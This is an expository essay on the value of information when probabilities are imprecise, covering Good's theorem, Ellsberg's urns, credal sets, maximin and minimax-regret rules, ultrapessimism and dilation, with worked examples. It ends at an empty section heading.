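# The value of information when probabilities are imprecise or unknown

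## The value of information and the problem of unknown probabilities

Value-of-information analysis is the part of decision theory that deals with how much it is worth to learn something before making a decision. An oil company can pay for a seismic survey before it drills, and a doctor can order another scan before she operates. The value of the survey or scan depends on what the company or doctor would do with the result.

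The standard method for valuing information, which dates from the middle of the twentieth century, requires one probability for every possibility that matters, such as the chance of oil or the chance of a tumour. For many decisions, no such number is credible. A new technology, for example, has no track record, and experts' estimates may differ by a factor of ten. Anyone who picks one figure knows that a rather different one would be about as easy to defend.

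The value of information is the most a decision-maker would pay to learn something before choosing. The value is negative if they would pay *not* to learn it. Information is free if it costs nothing and doesn't directly change any payoff. Under conditions given below, free information never has negative value for someone who assigns a single probability to each possibility. It can have negative value for someone who uses ranges of probabilities, depending on how they choose and how they revise the ranges.

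### The licensing decision

Suppose a regulator must either approve a new technology or withhold approval. Approval has a utility of +10 if the technology is safe and -100 if it is dangerous, while withholding approval has a utility of 0 either way. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the decision-maker. Any payment the regulator makes for information is measured in the same units and subtracted.

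Let p be the probability that the technology is dangerous. The expected utility of approval is the average of its payoffs, with the probabilities as weights:

10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p

The expected value of approval is above zero only when p is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. At p = 0.1 it is -1, so the regulator withholds approval and gets 0.

Now suppose she can get perfect information, which means finding out for certain whether the technology is safe before she decides. With probability 0.9 she learns that it is safe, approves it and gets 10. With probability 0.1 she learns that it is dangerous, withholds approval and gets 0. Her expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Without the information it would be 0, so the value of perfect information is 9. At p = 0.1, no report on the technology's safety can be worth more to her than that.

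Real tests give imperfect information. Take one that passes 60% of safe systems and 30% of dangerous ones.

- The probability of a pass is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57.
- After a pass, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence) gives a probability of danger of 0.03/0.57, or about 5.3%. That is below 1/11, so the regulator approves, with an expected utility of 10 − 110 × 0.0526, or about 4.21.
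- After a fail, which has probability 0.43, the probability of danger is 0.07/0.43, or about 16.3%. She withholds and gets 0.
- The prospect of testing first is therefore worth 0.57 × 4.21 + 0.43 × 0 = 2.4.

She would have had 0 without the test, so its value is 2.4. That is high for a test that lets through nearly a third of the dangerous systems, and it comes entirely from a pass changing her decision. At p = 0.05 the same test is worthless, because she would approve without it and would still approve after a fail, which raises the probability of danger only to 8.4%.

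| Probability of danger | Expected utility of approval | Value of perfect information | Value of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 8.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | -1 | 9 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | -12 | 8 | 0 |

The test has positive value only when p is between about 5.4% and 16.7%, and its value peaks at about 2.7 when p = 1/11. So a regulator who does not know whether p is nearer 1% or 10% cannot tell whether the test is worth nothing or 2.4.

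### Good's theorem

None of the values in the table is negative, because free information never lowers expected utility. The British statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 in a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer the probability based on more evidence about the race. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) presents the proof much as Good did.

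Take some acts j, some hypotheses Hᵢ about the world, and an experiment with possible results Eₖ. Write uᵢⱼ for the utility of act j if Hᵢ is true. For each act and each result, let

f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) × uᵢⱼ

The term f(j, k) is the part of act j's expected utility that comes from the cases where the result is Eₖ. Summing f(j, k) over all results gives the act's expected utility. Someone who chooses now must take one act for all cases, so the highest expected utility she can get is maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). Someone who waits can take the best act for each result, which gives her an expected utility of Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k).

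Let j* be the best act for someone who chooses now. For every result k, f(j*, k) is at most maxⱼ f(j, k), simply because j* is one of the acts in the running. Adding up these inequalities over all the results gives

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

which is the theorem. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, have a handy way to remember it: an average of maxima is at least as high as the maximum of the averages. The two sides are equal only if some single act is among the best after every result, as approval was at p = 0.05.

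Here are the values of f for the regulator at p = 0.1.

| | Pass | Fail | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | 5.4 − 3 = 2.4 | 3.6 − 7 = -3.4 | -1 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |

Someone who chooses now picks the row with the better sum, which is 0. Waiting for the test result lets them pick the better entry in each column, and those entries add up to 2.4.

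Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had a version of this result before Good, in two manuscript pages from the 1920s that were published only decades later as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. He plotted the expected utility of the best available act against the probability of an unknown proposition, and showed that the curve bends upwards. In the licensing decision, the curve falls in a straight line from 10 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1/11, and stays at 0 after that. The test changes p from 0.1 to either 0.053 or 0.163, and the average of these two, weighted by how likely each is, is still 0.1. The average height of the curve at the two points, weighted the same way, is 2.4, while its height at 0.1 is 0. On a curve that bends upwards, spreading out the probability without changing its average can never lower the average height.

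Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a closely related argument in 1931. Leonard Savage proved the result independently in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Good himself acknowledged the treatment of sampling information in Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Savage also explained the result without algebra. In a remark that Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, he noted that "the person is free to ignore the observation", so she can still achieve whatever she could have achieved without it.

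The theorem requires the information to be free. Bradley and Steele do not count a friend's offer to reveal the end of a novel as free information, because it would spoil the book. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms takes a case from an Abbott and Costello film, where Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. His test changes the thing it was meant to check. Skyrms also points out that the decision-maker must be certain, before she looks, that she will revise her beliefs by Bayes' rule and then pick the act with the highest expected utility. If she expects to react badly to the news, she has no guarantee that it will help.

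Free information can also leave someone worse off when other people react to her having it. Wheeler describes a two-player game by the economist Martin Osborne in which a player gets a payoff of 2 if neither side knows the state of the world, but at most 1.5 if she alone learns it, because her opponent knows that she knows and plays differently. The theorem also depends on Savage's kind of decision theory. Skyrms notes that it fails in evidential decision theory, where an act counts as good if taking it would be good news, because an agent may refuse free information that she expects to lead her to an act that is bad news. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion plainly false. However, Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to evidence that shifts probabilities without making anything certain.

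None of these exceptions applies to the licensing decision, because the regulator acts alone and her test does not alter the fact she is testing. The assumption that matters there is that she has a number for p.

### Ellsberg's urns

Savage argued that even someone who says "I can't put a number on it" has a probability, which her bets reveal. If her choices between bets satisfy certain axioms, she chooses *as if* she had a probability for every event and maximised expected utility, whether or not she thinks in those terms.

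Daniel Ellsberg attacked this argument in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). He asked people to imagine two urns. Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black in an unknown ratio. Urn II holds 50 red and 50 black. A bet on a colour pays $100 if the ball drawn is that colour. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but whether they bet on red or black, they would rather draw from Urn II.

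No probabilities fit these preferences. Preferring Urn II for red implies that red is more likely there than in Urn I, and preferring it for black implies the same for black. But the probabilities of red and black add up to 1 in each urn, so the two colors cannot both be more likely in Urn II.

His other example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The pairs differ only in that yellow loses for both bets in the first and wins for both in the second, so by Savage's axioms people who prefer red in the first pair should prefer "red or yellow" in the second. People seem to prefer the bets whose probabilities they know. The chance of red is 1/3 and the chance of "black or yellow" is 2/3, but the chance of black could be anything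 from 0 to 2/3, and that of "red or yellow" anything from 1/3 to 1. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, report that later experiments have confirmed the pattern.

Ellsberg's evidence that these choices are not simply mistakes was informal but hard to dismiss. He put the problems to leading decision theorists and gave them time to reconsider. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the axioms. Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully. Raiffa was inclined to break them but felt guilty about it, and thought that people needed more training. Savage broke his own axioms when Ellsberg last tested him, and stuck to his choices.

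A cleverer reply is that a person who flips a fair coin to decide which colour to back in Urn I wins with probability 1/2, whatever is in the urn, so Urn I is no worse than Urn II. Ellsberg acknowledged that flipping a coin could change people's choices, and he ruled it out by never letting the subject choose both the colour and the urn. This protects the example, but it also suggests that people's dislike of Urn I depends on their other options.

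Ellsberg attributed this unease to ambiguity, which is uncertainty about which probability is right, as opposed to risk, where the probabilities are known. He thought ambiguity could be high even when there is plenty of information, if the sources are unreliable or conflict with one another. He accepted that a person can always weigh the rival probabilities and reach a best estimate, but he thought her actions could reasonably depend partly on how far she trusts it. A regulator whose two experts put a probability at 1% and 10% is in much this position. She could average the two to get 5.5%, but it is not obvious that she should treat that figure like the known proportion of balls in Urn II.

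### Credal sets

The usual alternative to a single probability is a credal set, the set of all probability distributions that a decision-maker has not ruled out. Bradley and Steele, following the philosopher Isaac Levi, compare it to a committee whose members agree on what they want but disagree about how likely things are. For the regulator with two experts, the credal set could contain every p from 0.01 to 0.1.

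An option then has a range of expected utilities across the credal set, and the lowest and highest are called its lower and upper expectations. Approval has a lower expectation of -1 (at p = 0.1) and an upper expectation of 8.9 (at p = 0.01). Events have lower and upper probabilities in the same way. Wheeler explains these as prices. He would pay up to 10 euros for a ticket that pays 100 euros if Germany wins the next World Cup, and if he owned the ticket, he would sell it for no less than 90. Between those prices he would neither buy nor sell. His lower probability for a German win is therefore 0.1 and his upper probability is 0.9.

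The standard way to update on evidence is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the credal set, dropping any that gave the evidence zero probability. This is called prior-by-prior updating, generalised conditioning or full Bayesian updating. If the technology passes the regulator's test, her range for danger falls from 1%–10% to about 0.5%–5.3%. If it fails, the range rises to about 1.7%–16.3%. In some problems, however, the range for an event widens whatever the result, an effect known as dilation.

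A decision-maker with a credal set still needs a rule for choosing what to do. The table lists several, and its last column applies each to the choice between approving and withholding without a test, where p could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1.

| Rule | What it means | Licensing decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin | Choose the option whose worst outcome, over all states of the world, is best | Withhold (0 against -100) |
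| Maxmin expected utility, or gamma-maximin | Choose the option whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest | Withhold (0 against -1) |
| Minimax regret | Choose the option whose largest shortfall from the best available choice is smallest | Approve (a shortfall of at most 1, against 8.9) |
| Maximality | Exclude an option only if some other option has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set | Both options stay |
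| E-admissibility | Keep an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set | Both options stay |

In the minimax regret row, the shortfalls are in expected utility over the credal set. If the regulator instead compares outcomes state by state, approval can fall short by 100 and withholding by only 10, so she withholds. An option is admissible if a rule does not exclude it. Maximality and E-admissibility may each leave several admissible options and provide no way to choose between them. Two other approaches do not fit the table. The smooth model puts a second layer of probabilities over the credal set, and info-gap analysis starts from an estimate and measures how wrong it could be before an option fails.

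Maxmin expected utility reproduces the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn. A bet on red has an expected payoff of $33.33, while the expected payoff of a bet on black could be as low as 0. A bet on "black or yellow" has an expected payoff of $66.67, while that of a bet on "red or yellow" could be as low as $33.33. Maximin cannot explain these choices because, as Ellsberg observed, all four bets have the same worst outcome.

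Adopting a credal set does not necessarily make information less valuable. Under maxmin expected utility, the regulator withholds after a fail and approves after a pass, because even 5.3% is below 1/11. The lowest expected utility of this policy over the credal set is 2.4. Without the test she would withhold and get 0, so the test is worth 2.4, the same as at p = 0.1.

### Choosing step by step and planning ahead

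The figure of 2.4 depends on a prediction of what the regulator will do once she has the result. In step-by-step choice, which most of the literature calls sophisticated choice, a person predicts her own later choices and takes them into account in choosing now. Bradley and Steele illustrate it with Odysseus, who would most like to remain untied, hear the sirens and stay on board. He knows that he will jump if he is free when he hears them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. The alternative is planning ahead, which means deciding in advance what to do after each result and keeping to it.

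With one probability, the difference does not matter. For each result k, the best plan takes the act j with the highest f(j, k). After result k arrives, the expected utility of each act j is f(j, k) divided by the probability of k. Dividing every act's figure by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so the act chosen in the plan is still the best one.

With a credal set and maxmin expected utility, this can fail. A plan's value is its expected utility under the distribution that is worst for the plan *as a whole*, which may not be the one that looks worst after a particular result. For example, suppose a ball is drawn from Ellsberg's urn, which has 30 red balls. A bettor wins $100 if the ball is yellow, and may also name red or black as a second winning colour. Let dollars stand for utilities.

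She names black because it wins on 60 of the 90 balls, whatever the mix, for an expected $66.67. If she named red and there were no yellow balls, she would win on only 30, for an expected $33.33.

Now someone offers to tell her for free, before she names a colour, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins whichever colour she names. If it is not, she updates prior by prior. The probability of red is then between 1/3 (if the other 60 balls are all black) and 1 (if none are), and the probability of black is between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst-case expected payoff, $33.33 against $0, so she names red.

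If she plans ahead, she resolves to name black if the ball is not yellow and keeps to it. Her expectation is still $66.67, so the information neither helps nor harms her. If she chooses step by step, she foresees that she will name red. Accepting the information then amounts to a bet on "red or yellow", with a lowest expectation of $33.33, while refusing it keeps her expectation at $66.67. She would therefore pay up to $33.33 *not* to be told. A bettor with a single probability does not have this problem. If she believes that there are 40 black balls, for instance, she names black whether or not she has heard that the ball is not yellow.

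The problem arises because black and yellow offset each other. One fewer black ball means one more yellow ball, so a bettor who wins on either color need not care about the mix. Once she learns that the drawn ball is not yellow, she can win only on black, which is the kind of bet she dislikes.

As Savage remarked, she is free to ignore the observation and name black. But once she has heard it, she has updated her probabilities, and by her own rule black is the worse choice. Bradley and Steele favour step-by-step choice for this sort of reason. They hold that a person has to predict what she will do later, because she cannot control it now. Someone who plans ahead avoids paying to stay ignorant, but only if she can name black when her rule and her revised probabilities both favour red.

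## A worst-case decision-maker who pays for no experiment

Someone who plans ahead never pays to avoid information, but she may refuse to pay anything to get it. Savage raised this as an objection to maximin. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) describes a man who is about to use a ladder when it occurs to him that it may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one gives him a utility of -1 whether or not the old one was sound. Using it gives him 1 if it is sound and -10 if it is defective.

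Under maximin he buys the new ladder, because -1 is better than -10. If he can test the old one for free, but the test sometimes passes defective ladders, he throws the old ladder away whatever the result. No test can get him more than -1 if the ladder is defective, and using it after a pass would bring his expected payoff in that case below -1. A perfect test would let him use a sound ladder without worsening his worst case, but he still wouldn't pay for it, because it wouldn't improve his worst case. Savage thought this absurd and called the rule "utterly untenable for statistics". The fault is usually called ultrapessimism.

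The licensing decision has the same structure if the probability of danger could be anything from 0 to 1. The regulator can guarantee herself a payoff of 0 by withholding approval. Perfect information cannot get her more than 0 from a dangerous technology, so her worst case stays the same and the information is worth nothing to her. The imperfect test passes 30% of dangerous systems, so a plan to approve after a pass would have an expected payoff of -30 if the technology is dangerous, and she therefore withholds approval even after a pass.

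Savage discusses another example, from the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann, in which a forecaster watches n tosses of a coin with unknown bias. She then names a number x between 0 and 1 and pays a fine on the next toss, (1 − x)² if it lands heads and x² if it lands tails. Under maximin she names 1/2, even after a thousand heads in a row.

### Least favourable priors

These cases have a common cause. A prior is a probability distribution over the states of the world, held before any evidence comes in. A Bayesian here has a single prior and maximises expected utility. Let V₀(p) be the highest expected utility a Bayesian with prior p can get without the information, and V₁(p) the highest she can get with it.

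Suppose there are finitely many states, acts and results, and that the maximin agent may randomise, for instance by rolling dice to decide whether to approve. Write U(δ, p) for the expected utility of a randomised plan δ under prior p. She wants the plan whose lowest expected utility is highest. U is linear in the probabilities that make up the plan and linear in p, so by John von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928) the order of the two steps makes no difference:

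max over δ of [min over p of U(δ, p)] = min over p of [max over δ of U(δ, p)] = min over p of V₁(p)

Without the information, the same argument gives the lowest value of V₀(p). A payment reduces her payoff equally in every state, so the most she would pay is

value of information = min V₁(p) − min V₀(p)

Statisticians call a prior least favourable if V₀ is at its lowest there. Information has zero value to a maximin agent who plans ahead exactly when it is worthless to a Bayesian with some least favourable prior. By Good's theorem V₁ is never below V₀, so the value is never negative. If the information is worthless at a least favourable prior p\*, then V₁(p\*) = V₀(p\*), so the minimum of V₁ is no higher than the minimum of V₀, and the value is zero. Conversely, suppose the two minima are equal, and let q be a prior at which V₁ is lowest. V₀(q) cannot be above V₁(q), which equals the minimum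 of V₀, so q is least favourable and the information is worthless there. The proof also covers maxmin expected utility, as long as the credal set is closed and convex.

The man with the ladder, the regulator and the forecaster each value evidence as if they were already certain of the answer, though none of them is. The man's least favourable prior is certainty that the ladder is defective, and someone certain of that has no use for tests. The regulator's V₀ is lowest for every p from 1/11 to 1, which includes certainty of danger. The forecaster's least favourable prior is certainty that the coin is fair, because her expected fine is then at least 1/4 whatever she has seen.

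A least favourable prior need not assign probability 1 to a single state. *When Ignorance is Bliss* shows that ignoring an observation is minimax optimal for an agent who knows how likely an event is but not how the observation relates to it. A regulator is in this position if she knows that p is exactly 0.1 but has no idea how a test's results relate to danger. Her payoff without the test is the same however the two are related, so all the possible relationships are equally unfavourable. In one of them the results are independent of danger, which is enough to make the test worthless to her.

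Information can still have positive value under maximin. Suppose that withholding a safe technology had a payoff of -10 instead of 0. The best payoff the regulator could guarantee without information would then be -8.33, by approving with probability 1/12. Perfect information would raise that guarantee to 0, so she would pay up to 8.33 for it. Savage's objection is strongest when a cautious option does as well in the worst state as any other option, which is how people often think of withholding approval.

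### Minimax regret in the licensing decision

Savage's own remedy was to apply the worst-case rule to regret, which is the shortfall in each state from the best payoff available in that state. He preferred to call it "loss" because he found "regret" charged with emotion. For a Bayesian with prior p, the smallest expected regret achievable without information equals the value of perfect information, because perfect information removes all regret. In the licensing decision, this value reaches its maximum of 9.09 at p = 1/11.

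The table gives the regulator's expected payoffs in each state under several plans.

| Plan | If safe | If dangerous | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Approve with probability 1/11 | 0.91 | -9.09 | -9.09 | 9.09 |
| Test, and approve after every pass | 6 | -30 | -30 | 30 |
| Test, and approve after a pass with probability 5/18 | 1.67 | -8.33 | -8.33 | 8.33 |
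| Get perfect information and act on it | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without information, she does best by approving with probability 1/11, which gives a regret of 9.09 in either state. Perfect information reduces her regret to 0, so it is worth 9.09. With the test, her best plan is to withhold after a fail and approve with probability 5/18 after a pass. That lowers her largest regret to 8.33, so the test is worth 0.76.

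A Bayesian with p = 1/11 would pay about 2.7 for the same test. The minimax-regret figure is lower because the least favourable prior, the one that leaves the regulator with the most regret, changes once she has the test. It becomes 1/6, where a pass would only just persuade a Bayesian to approve, so the test is worth nothing to him.

The 0.76 also depends on randomising. If the regulator cannot randomise, she withholds, with a largest regret of 10. Approving after every pass would raise that regret to 30, so the test is worth nothing to her. A biased coin would be worth 0.91, because it would let her approve with probability 1/11. Similarly, Manski (2021) proves in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* that someone who chooses between treatments as if an estimate were true can lower the largest regret by using uninformative data, simply because the data vary at random.

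If the regulator can also randomise over whether to buy the test, as Savage allowed, she may buy it at prices above 0.76. At a price of 1, she can buy it with probability 5/18, approving if it passes, and withhold approval without testing the rest of the time. Her largest regret, including the fee, is then 8.61, which is still below 9.09. So 0.76 is the most she would pay if she had to commit to buying.

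Minimizing the largest regret also gives the forecaster a reason to pay for tosses. Her largest regret is 1/4 with no tosses and 1/(4(1 + √n)²) after n tosses, or about 0.002 after a hundred. Savage gives an example in which evidence is valuable although it changes nobody's mind. Peter is certain that 55% of a large electorate voted for a proposal, Paul is certain that 55% voted against it, and they must place a joint bet on which side won. Without evidence, they cannot get their largest regret below 0.5. If they agree to bet on whichever side has the majority in a random sample of 1,001 ballots, it falls to about 0.0008. Neither would pay for the sample if he were betting alone, since each thinks he already knows which side won.

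### Parmigiani's challenge and Sadler's reply

Savage concluded that ultrapessimism was a fault of maximin only. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, disputed this with an example in which minimax regret is ultrapessimistic and maximin is not. For problems with two final acts and finitely many states, where the decision-maker can gather evidence in stages, he derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a rule to be ultrapessimistic. He also showed that for every table of payoffs or regrets with at least three states, some experiment makes the minimax rule ultrapessimistic.

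Adding a third state to the licensing decision shows how this can happen. Suppose the technology may also be mildly harmful, in which case approval yields -50. A detector always identifies mild harm but cannot tell a safe technology from a dangerous one. The regulator's largest regret comes from those two states (10 if she withholds a safe technology, 100 if she approves a dangerous one), so it remains 9.09 with the detector, and she would pay nothing for it. A Bayesian who thought the technology 90% likely to be safe, 8% mildly harmful and 2% dangerous would pay 4.

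Savage's book contains a starker case, a few pages before the ladder. Three numbered coins are either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny, and a person must guess whether the odd coin is a penny or a dime. A wrong guess means a loss of 8. With no evidence, he guesses at random and his largest regret is 4. Looking at coin 1 does not reduce that regret. Under one of the least favourable priors, coin 1 is the odd one half the time, whether the odd coin is a penny or a dime, so he learns nothing from seeing it. To keep his largest regret at 4, he must still guess at random after looking, which is how the man with the ladder treats his tests.

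Savage's solution was to pick the coin to inspect at random and guess that the odd coin is of the other kind from the one inspected. The guess is then wrong one time in three, so the largest regret falls to 8/3, and the inspection is well worth the fee of 1 that Savage sets. The person has to commit in advance, because if coin 1 is drawn and he then reconsiders whether to pay to inspect it, he will decide not to.

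In *Minimax and the value of information*, Sadler (2015) defends minimax regret. In some problems no experiment has any value under maximin, whereas one can always devise an experiment that a minimax-regret agent would pay for. Bayesians also turn down some relevant experiments. For example, a regulator with p = 0.05 would turn down the test.

The existence claim is right but modest. Perfect information removes all regret, so anyone who faces some regret will pay for it, but few available experiments are perfect. The comparison with Bayesians helps less than it seems to, because a Bayesian's refusal depends on her beliefs. The Bayesian with p = 0.05 declines the test but would buy it if she thought danger more likely. The minimax-regret regulator declines the detector however common mild harm may be, because her largest regrets are in other states. Parmigiani therefore seems right that regret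 does not cure the fault completely. Savage can still make the narrower claim that regret stops a safe option from making *all* evidence worthless. In his preface to the 1972 edition he conceded more, listing minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

### The worth of data in treatment choice

The issue matters in research on treatment choice, where a planner uses data on some people to decide which of two treatments to give to others. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) confirms Savage's complaint for problems in which even unlimited data would not settle which treatment is better, showing that a planner who follows maximin keeps the status quo regardless of the data.

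Under minimax regret, data from a clean trial do have value. *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* (2024) finds that the largest regret is proportional to the standard errors of the estimates, which shrink as the sample grows. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) considers a planner who minimises the average *square* of regret instead. In a simple trial with normally distributed outcomes, the worst case for this planner is about 0.12σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of outcomes and n is the sample size. About 1,200 subjects are enough to keep the square root of that figure below 1% of σ.

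When data are missing, the value of further observations can drop abruptly to zero. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, considers treatments that either succeed or fail, and a sample that represents only a share of the population. The rest may respond differently, as people who never volunteer for trials might. Even an infinite sample then leaves regret equal to half the missing share. Stoye was surprised to find that a finite sample reaches this limit exactly, after which further observations are worth nothing. If 10% of the population is missing, his formula gives a limit of 127 observations. If half or more is missing, a single observation gives the same guarantee as a million. A planner who cannot rule out that the sample represents almost nobody can minimise her largest regret without using the data at all. The cause is again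 a least favourable prior under which the data are uninformative.

Sample size can be irrelevant for other reasons. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) studies planners who care about a quantile of outcomes, such as the median. Whatever the number of observations, their lowest achievable worst-case regret is min{q, 1 − q}, where q is that quantile under one of the treatments.

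Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, ask how many members of a population to test before giving everyone else the treatment that did better. The drawback of testing is that half of those tested get the worse treatment. If the planner puts no limit on the difference between treatments, the largest regret is infinite for every test size. If she limits the difference but not the noise in the outcomes, the largest regret is finite but still the same for every size, so minimax regret gives her no reason to prefer one size in either case. With the noise known and a population of 500, the best test size is 100 people if the difference is at most 1, 56 if it is at most 3, and 24 if it is at most 10, so the answer depends heavily on a limit she has to choose herself. Kawato and Sakaguchi suggest ruling out bad sizes instead. Under a normal approximation, testing a third of the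 population gives less regret than any larger test, for any level of noise and any nonzero difference between the treatments.

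## Two urns: how information can widen a range of probabilities

A worst-case decision-maker who plans ahead may place no value on data but never pays to avoid them, while one who chooses step by step sometimes does. The bettor at Ellsberg's urn would pay because one of the two possible reports, that the ball is not yellow, would leave her with a wide range of probabilities. When dilation occurs, the range for an event widens whichever report she hears.

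The philosophers Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out dilation to Good after he published his theorem. He answered in 1974 with a note, *A Little Learning Can Be Dangerous*. According to Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation*, this was the first discussion of dilation in print.

### Two tosses of a coin

The standard example comes from Peter Walley's book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), and *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) gives a short version. Someone tosses a coin twice. The probability of heads is exactly 1/2 on each toss, but nobody knows whether the second toss depends on the first. The person tossing might, for instance, secretly arrange for the second toss to match or differ from the first. The credal set contains every joint distribution that gives heads a probability of 1/2 on each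 toss.

Let m be the probability that both tosses land heads. The other entries follow from it.

| | Second toss heads | Second toss tails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First toss heads | m | 1/2 − m | 1/2 |
| First toss tails | 1/2 − m | m | 1/2 |

Nothing is known about m except that it lies between 0 and 1/2. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the second is m divided by 1/2, or 2m. If the first lands tails, it is 1 − 2m. Either value could be anything from 0 to 1, so seeing the first toss widens the probability of heads on the second from exactly 1/2 to the whole range.

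The range widens because the dependence between the tosses is unknown. Someone who knew that m was 1/2 could infer the second toss from the first, because the two would always match. They could also infer it if they knew that m was 0, because the two would then always differ. Someone who doesn't know m may have seen decisive evidence but can't tell which result it supports.

### A bet on a marble

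Bradley and Steele use a similar case to show how dilation can lead someone to pay to avoid information. Two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Together they hold ten black marbles and ten white ones, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Declining the bet gives 0.

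Let k be the number of black marbles in X, so that Y holds 10 − k. The probability of black is

1/2 × k/10 + 1/2 × (10 − k)/10 = 1/2

Since k cancels out, the probability is 1/2 however the marbles are split. The bet's expected value is therefore 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 1 = 1 under every distribution in the credal set, so the bettor takes it.

Now suppose she first learns which urn the coin selected. If it is X, the probability of black is k/10 and the bet is worth 0.4k − 1. If it is Y, the bet is worth 3 − 0.4k. Either way, k could be anything from 0 to 10, so the bet's value ranges from −1 to 3.

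Under maxmin expected utility she declines, because -1 is worse than 0. If she chooses step by step, she foresees that she will decline whichever urn it is. Being told which urn it is would leave her with 0 instead of a bet worth 1, so she would pay any amount below 1 not to be told.

A Bayesian who was certain of k would never do this. The table shows what the same information is worth to her.

| Black marbles in X | Value of the bet if the urn is X | Value of the bet if the urn is Y | Value of learning the urn |
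| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.2 | -0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 3 | -1 | 0.5 |

With k = 8, for example, she bets if the urn is X and declines if it is Y, for an expected 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1, which is 0.1 more than she could get without the information. By Good's theorem the last column can't contain a negative number for any k, so a bettor who held any single distribution in the set would accept the information. But under every one of those distributions, declining the bet after both results gives up an expected 1. The loss for the bettor who holds the whole set comes from declining, which she knows she will do once she has the information, so it makes sense for her to pay to avoid it.

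### When dilation occurs

The conditions for dilation concern how an event A depends on a result B. One measure of dependence under a distribution P is

S(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

This equals P(A | B)/P(A), so it is above 1 if B makes A more likely, below 1 if B makes A less likely, and 1 if the two are independent. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) proved several theorems about dilation in the first systematic study of it, and Pedersen and Wheeler restate them.

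- If an observation dilates A, then for each result B, S is below 1 under any distribution that gives A its lowest probability after B, and above 1 under any that gives A its highest.
- If the credal set is also closed and convex (it includes its boundary and every weighted average of its members), then for each result it contains a distribution under which A and that result are independent.
- Dilation is certain if, for each result, S is below 1 under some distribution that gives A its lowest probability *before* the observation, and above 1 under some distribution that gives A its highest.

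The conditions become much simpler when A starts with an exact probability, as in the coin and urn cases. A then dilates if and only if every result is evidence for A under some distributions in the credal set and evidence against A under others. Learning that the urn is X is evidence for black if k is above 5 and against black if k is below 5.

The regulator's test in the licensing decision does not dilate her range for danger. Safe systems pass it more often than dangerous ones, so a pass is evidence against danger under every distribution she considers. Her range moves down after a pass and up after a fail. Her uncertainty about the probability of danger does not cause dilation if she knows which result is evidence for danger and which is evidence against it.

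When A does not start with an exact probability, dilation occurs only if the uncertainty about the dependence is large compared with the uncertainty about A itself. Wasserman and Seidenfeld work through this case using credal sets built from two distributions in which the dependence runs in opposite directions.

There is no agreed general condition for dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler proposed one that uses distributions that come close to giving A its lowest and highest conditional probabilities, in place of those that give the exact values. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, showed that it does not hold in general. *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, whose acknowledgments mention their example, contains a further proof of a condition of this kind.

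Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1997) also measured how far ranges widen. Their measure, the extent of dilation, is the smallest increase in the range's width across the possible results. For the marble, the width grows from 0 to 1 after either result, so the extent is 1, the largest possible.

### How common it is

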